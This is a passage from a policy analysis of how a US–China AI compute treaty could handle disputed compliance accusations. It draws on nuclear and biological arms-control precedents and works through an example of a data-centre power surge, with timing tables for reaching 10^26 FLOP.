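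To argue that it has no hidden chips, a state would have to start from the number of chips that exist. If manufacturers' records show that a country received a million H100s and inspectors have located 990,000, the other 10,000 could still perform 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. Smuggled chips would not appear in the country's import records. Scattered chips are also a concern. In work that MIRI summarises, Robi Rahman estimated that less than $4 billion of hardware, divided among sites too small to trigger monitoring, could exceed 10^26 FLOP.

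Past this point the evidence comes mostly from people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, puts methods for finding covert projects in a separate category. Its options include international search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering. The paper describes whistleblower protection as an easy first step because it requires no new technology. If a secret site employed 100 people who knew its purpose, and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63 per cent. A government that could threaten their families might greatly reduce that chance.

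A search that finds nothing lowers suspicion without ending it. Suppose intelligence, whistleblowers and chip tracking have independent chances of 50, 40 and 30 per cent of finding a hidden site. All three would miss it 21 per cent of the time. After three empty searches, an analyst who initially put the probability of a hidden site at 2 per cent should lower it to 0.4 per cent, while one who started at 30 per cent should still put it at about 8 per cent. The accused state can invite more searches, but no document it produced could reduce either estimate to zero.

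### When the accuser rejects the proof

An accuser may have an honest reason to reject a proof. Cankaya points out that a failed match does not show whether somebody cheated, a cosmic ray altered a bit or the checking software had a bug. The 3,200 challenges that would probably catch a cheat who falsified one record in 1,000 would be just as likely to find a mismatch at an honest site where faults affected the same share of records. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical errors beforehand, and to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

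Other objections would be harder to answer. An accuser could accept every record from the 10,000-chip site and still say that the run happened elsewhere, or that 97 per cent is not enough. Daley thinks a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can limit what a state reveals, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept and whom to trust to judge unclear evidence.

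A good proof may still be worth having because it could persuade others besides the accuser. Some zero-knowledge proofs require a live exchange between two parties, and an outsider who did not choose the challenges might suspect them of arranging the result. Others, including the kind that *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* uses, consist of a single file that any government can check on its own computers. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that third parties find it hard to verify national intelligence. An accuser relying on secret sources would therefore be asking its allies to trust its word over a calculation they could repeat themselves.

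## Who would settle a disputed accusation, and by what steps?

Under the US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, each government judged the other's compliance for itself, and the two met in a commission to argue about it. No court or inspectorate ruled on accusations. An AI treaty could go further by requiring a technical body to establish the facts by a deadline, while leaving governments to decide how to respond. Past disputes suggest that this procedure would settle many honest misunderstandings but achieve much less once one side no longer wanted the treaty.

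### Seven steps

A procedure for the reference treaty might run as follows. The deadlines are illustrative and add up to 21 days.

1. The accusing government files a written allegation that names the site, the dates, the rule and the evidence.
2. Within a day, the secretariat sends the accused government a confidential request for clarification and tells the operator to preserve its records.
3. The accused government has five days to answer. If it stays silent, the case moves on anyway.
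4. The secretariat takes two days to compare the answer with earlier declarations and the treaty's list of innocent explanations.
5. If doubt remains, a technical panel has a week to run tests, such as repeating a random sample of the site's recorded work.
6. If the tests do not settle the matter, inspectors get managed access within four days.
7. Two days later, the panel gives both governments a finding that states its confidence and any dissent.

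Existing documents already describe parts of this process. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* asks states to try to clear up doubts between themselves first, without giving up their right to demand an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar escalation for ambiguous evidence, starting with a simple question, then a closer investigation of the suspicious site, then more intrusive checks. Operators have a reason to keep good records, because a close investigation would be expensive for them.

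The requirement for a specific allegation matters because vagueness can help to destroy a treaty, as it did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) recounts that the United States first complained to Russia about a cruise missile in 2013 but did not identify it until late 2017. The treaty's commission first met about it in late 2016. The United States never gave Russia its evidence that Russia had tested the missile to a forbidden range. Russia almost certainly knew which missile the United States meant, but it could say that it did not know what it was supposed to correct. The treaty ended in August 2019 without the two governments ever having agreed on the basic facts.

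### Why the panel should not choose the penalty

If a finding automatically led to sanctions, governments would fight over every technical question as if it were the sanction itself, and would choose experts for their loyalty. The same facts can also justify different responses. In 2007 Russia tested an existing type of missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say this would normally have counted as a violation of the START treaty, and arguably a militarily significant one. But the United States chose not to press the matter, and the treaty's commission agreed that a red-painted box on the container would let inspectors tell the new missile from the old one. Both sides apparently understood the facts and made a political choice to accept them.

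In its January 2025 report on New START, the U.S. State Department considered whether Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits separately from whether its violations threatened American security. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but did not rule out a small excess of warheads. It did not conclude that the violations threatened American security. A panel could separate the two questions in the same way, although its finding should carry more weight than one government's report on its rival.

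The panel should report how strong the evidence is rather than how likely the accused is to be guilty, because governments that start with different suspicions will reach different conclusions from the same evidence. It should include any dissent in the same document, since American officials found it easy to omit the dissents about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

Governments also need a response to findings that stay ambiguous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties, so that a state cannot build up a serious violation from a series of small, doubtful ones.

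### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their first missile treaties. Each sent a commissioner and advisers to Geneva. The commissioners took turns presiding, could write to each other between sessions, and kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish them. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing, describes the questions each side had raised.

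Many of those questions ended undramatically. In 1973 American analysts saw a new kind of silo under construction at Soviet missile bases. Silos for missiles would have broken a freeze on new launchers, but the Soviets said these were control posts. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977. In another case, a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The Soviets denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it.

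The Soviets complained in turn about large shelters over American missile silos, which could block the view from satellites. Washington said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but it made them almost 50 per cent smaller and stopped using them in May 1979. In both the radar and shelter cases, a government could change its behaviour without admitting guilt.

American officials also dropped some suspicions before raising them. In 1975 they investigated whether the Soviets had used something like a laser to blind American satellites. The cause turned out to be large fires along broken gas pipelines, but newspapers still reported the episode as a Soviet violation.

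The witnesses at the hearing, the current and former American commissioners, had reason to praise their own work, and the Senate was considering another treaty that would rely on the commission. Still, satellites could check many of the outcomes they described. Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, thought privacy mattered because it let the two sides discuss an ambiguous event without outsiders concluding that somebody had cheated.

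This became harder after 1981. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission and that public allegations of Soviet cheating limited useful discussion there. The administration did raise the Krasnoyarsk radar in the commission in 1983, where Soviet representatives eventually had to concede that it was poorly suited to tracking objects in space. But Podvig and Woolf attribute the final Soviet admission largely to politics. Moscow wanted the START treaty, and American officials had said the Senate would be unlikely to approve it while the radar dispute continued.

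### New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission

New START had a similar commission. Its first session lasted 12 days and covered technical issues, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The commission could also adjust the treaty's procedures, and one of its agreements changed how the two sides decided which missile-test data to exchange. The American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller told The Moscow Times (2010) that no disagreement in the earlier START commission ever became an alleged violation and that the most significant ones were resolved.

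Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* explains that the rules required at least two sessions a year, and a session within 45 days of the date a party requested. The United States and Russia were due to meet in Cairo in November 2022 to discuss inspections, which had been on hold for nearly three years, but Russia called off the meeting a day beforehand. The Arms Control Association reports that a Russian deputy foreign minister cited both technical complaints about American compliance and the war in Ukraine. Washington proposed an emergency session in March 2023, but Moscow refused, and the State Department recorded no sessions in 2023 or 2024.

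The commission could not work unless both governments attended, so either could stop it by staying away. A procedure that moves to the next step when a deadline passes would remove that veto. Inspectors would still need permission to enter a data centre, but the panel could record a refusal in its finding. The 45-day limit would also be too long for AI, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP more than two weeks before the first meeting.

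### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia stepped up its claims that American-funded laboratories there were violating the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes this as the escalation of a disinformation campaign that was about ten years old. NATO and the G7 governments warned that Russia might use such allegations as a pretext for using unconventional weapons itself.

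The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Its Article V allows a state to request a consultation, and Article VI allows it to complain to the UN Security Council. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos traces how Russia used both. On 13 June 2022 it sent Washington a diplomatic note, which the Americans said contained assertions but no questions. Russia found the American reply inadequate and on 29 June requested a consultation, which took place in September.

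Russia cited an American patent, a drone that could spray aerosols, American funding, and microbe collections that it said did not match the diseases common in Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) supported the last point with public-health data. None of this is specific to weapons, since ordinary medical laboratories also receive foreign money and store dangerous microbes.

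The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 member states attended and reached no consensus on the outcome. Lentzos counts 42 states that rejected Russia's claims and eight that thought Russia had raised questions worth answering. Only Russia alleged a violation. In October Russia took essentially the same evidence to the Security Council and proposed that the council's 15 members investigate and report within about a month. The proposal failed on 2 November, 142 days after Russia's first note, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions.

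Nobody tested the evidence at any stage. A UN official told the council that the organisation had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. At the consultation, any conclusion needed consensus, so Russia could block a finding that rejected its claims. The only other consultation under Article V, over Cuba's 1997 claim that the United States had spread crop-eating insects, was also inconclusive. A neutral panel might not have satisfied Russia in 2022, but it could have given the 25 states that stayed silent something to go on besides the claims of the countries involved. Lentzos warns that nothing prevents Russia from filing more requests.

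### Who would investigate under an AI treaty?

Daley would leave the first checks to the joint secretariat and the sensitive technical questions to the jointly trusted panel. The parties would agree in advance on threat models, descriptions of how a state might cheat and with what resources, such as by splitting a run between two sites and disguising its power use. An accuser could not then suggest a new way the accused might have cheated during a dispute and complain that the panel had failed to rule it out. Daley also wants experts to disclose their funding and other researchers to repeat the tests.

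A joint secretariat would be unusual for two countries. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of the bilateral arrangements relied on the parties' own inspectors, while almost half of the multilateral ones used an institution. The researchers argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

The proposed automatic triggers for an inquiry would belong to a multilateral body that monitors electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services. They would spare small states from having to accuse a great power or its ally, and they might also protect the accused, because a routine inquiry is less damaging than a public charge.

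Automatic triggers could produce many false alarms, though. At the rate that Kimpson and colleagues found in their simulated day-long power test, 500 innocent sites would set off about 270 a year. A trigger would therefore do better to start the procedure at the request for clarification, leaving inspections for alarms that the answer does not explain. The parties would still have to argue about how sensitive to make the triggers, and a government looking for a pretext could leak news of an alarm.

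### A power surge and a missing notice

Suppose an American site has declared 40,000 H100s and normally draws 35 megawatts, all of which has been explained. On 1 March, Chinese satellites detect more cooling fans turning, and analysts estimate that the load has jumped to 58 megawatts, about what the declared chips would draw at full power. Shipping records suggest that the same company received another 20,000 H100s in February, but nobody has filed a transfer notice. If all 60,000 chips began training one model on 1 March, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP around 18 April. China files its allegation on 8 March.

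| Day | What happens | Chips that could still be hiding a run | Time they would need to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (8 March) | Beijing files the allegation | 60,000 | 48 days |
| 1 | The secretariat questions Washington privately; the operator must keep its records | 60,000 | 48 days |
| 6 | Washington says the company launched a new assistant and left the new chips in a warehouse; it files the late notice | 60,000 | 48 days |
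| 8 | Customer traffic explains 17 of the extra 23 megawatts | 24,100 | 4 months |
| 15 | The panel's reruns explain another 4 megawatts | 21,400 | 4½ months |
| 19 | Inspectors find 2,450 of the 2,500 new servers, with eight chips in each | 1,800 | More than 4 years |
| 21 (29 March) | The panel issues its finding | 1,800 | More than 4 years |

To check that the servers in the warehouse are real, the inspectors switch on 100 of them, chosen at random. If one in 20 were a dummy, they would find at least one more than 99 per cent of the time.

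The panel finds that the company broke the rule on transfer notices. It also finds strong evidence against a run above the threshold on these chips, but notes that 50 servers are missing and that it did not search for secret sites elsewhere. Beijing can truthfully announce that it caught a violation, but the panel's findings also show that the violation was a late notice.

In this case, the warehouse visit settled far more of the dispute than the week of reruns did. The secretariat should have started both on day 8, which would have brought the finding forward to day 17.

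### Would 21 days be fast enough?

A violator benefits from every day of delay. The table assumes, as in the example, that the run starts a week before the allegation and that the full procedure takes 21 days.

| H100s in the run | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Stage of the dispute by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | Finished more than eight months earlier |
| 60,000 | 48 days | Finished almost three weeks earlier |
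| 100,000 | 29 days | Finished a day earlier |
| 200,000 | 14 to 15 days | Secretariat still checking declarations |
| 650,000 | 4 to 5 days | No allegation yet |

The last row shows roughly what a 950-megawatt site could hold. At sites that large, an investigation after the fact cannot give the warning the treaty is meant to provide, so they would need continuous monitoring. However, a run may be far from finished when it passes the threshold. On 60,000 chips, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take nearly five months, and the procedure would end about four months before the run did.

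Temporary limits on the site could stop a suspected run while the panel works. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to switch off chips whose activity the treaty body cannot verify. But a government that could shut down a rival's data centre by filing an allegation would have a strong reason to file false ones. A three-week shutdown of 40,000 H100s would cost about $40 million at $2 an hour per chip, a price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses in another calculation. The draft also allows limits on the connections between chips, which would cost less because the site could keep answering most customers' questions.

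### Secret evidence and distrusted experts

A government may have learned of a violation from a spy or an intercepted message that it cannot show to a panel. It could still use that secret evidence to choose which site and dates to name, and let the panel gather its own evidence there. The Standing Consultative Commission worked in much this way. Graybeal told the senators that the Americans had raised the air-defence radar without revealing their intelligence sources. With this approach, secret evidence could start an inquiry but would not count in the finding. Some real violations would go unproved, but otherwise the panel would have to take the accuser's word.

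The governments may also distrust the panel. Daley accepts that its work cannot create shared assurance if they doubt its members or how it handles their secrets. Independent experts would be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so many of the best-qualified people will have worked for a company with a stake in the result. Each government could name a third of the panel and jointly choose the rest from other countries. Before any dispute, the parties could also test the panel on recordings of known workloads from both countries and publish how often it was wrong. A government could still reject a later finding, but it would have to explain why it had accepted the same methods in the tests.

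### Penalties for bad accusations

Penalties could discourage pretextual accusations, but they might also deter honest ones. For example, a government could reasonably raise concerns about a large undeclared site even if most such sites turned out to be innocent. If governments were punished for every mistaken accusation, they would keep such suspicions to themselves.

The treaty should therefore punish dishonesty and abuse, but not honest mistakes. Faking evidence would itself breach the treaty, and a government could not refile a rejected allegation without new evidence. That second rule would have stopped Russia from taking much the same dossier from the consultation to the Security Council. The parties could also limit each government to a few inspection requests a year to discourage it from wasting them.

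Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. After an inspection, the council can consider whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. An AI treaty between two governments could not copy the vote, because neither would vote against its own request. The decision would have to go to the panel's members from other countries.

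No procedure can stop a determined accuser from ignoring the finding and leaving the treaty. But a quick, public finding would make it harder for that government to persuade others to join its sanctions or to treat its withdrawal as self-defence. Even the weak procedure of 2022 left Russia as the only state claiming a violation, though Russia did not withdraw the claim.
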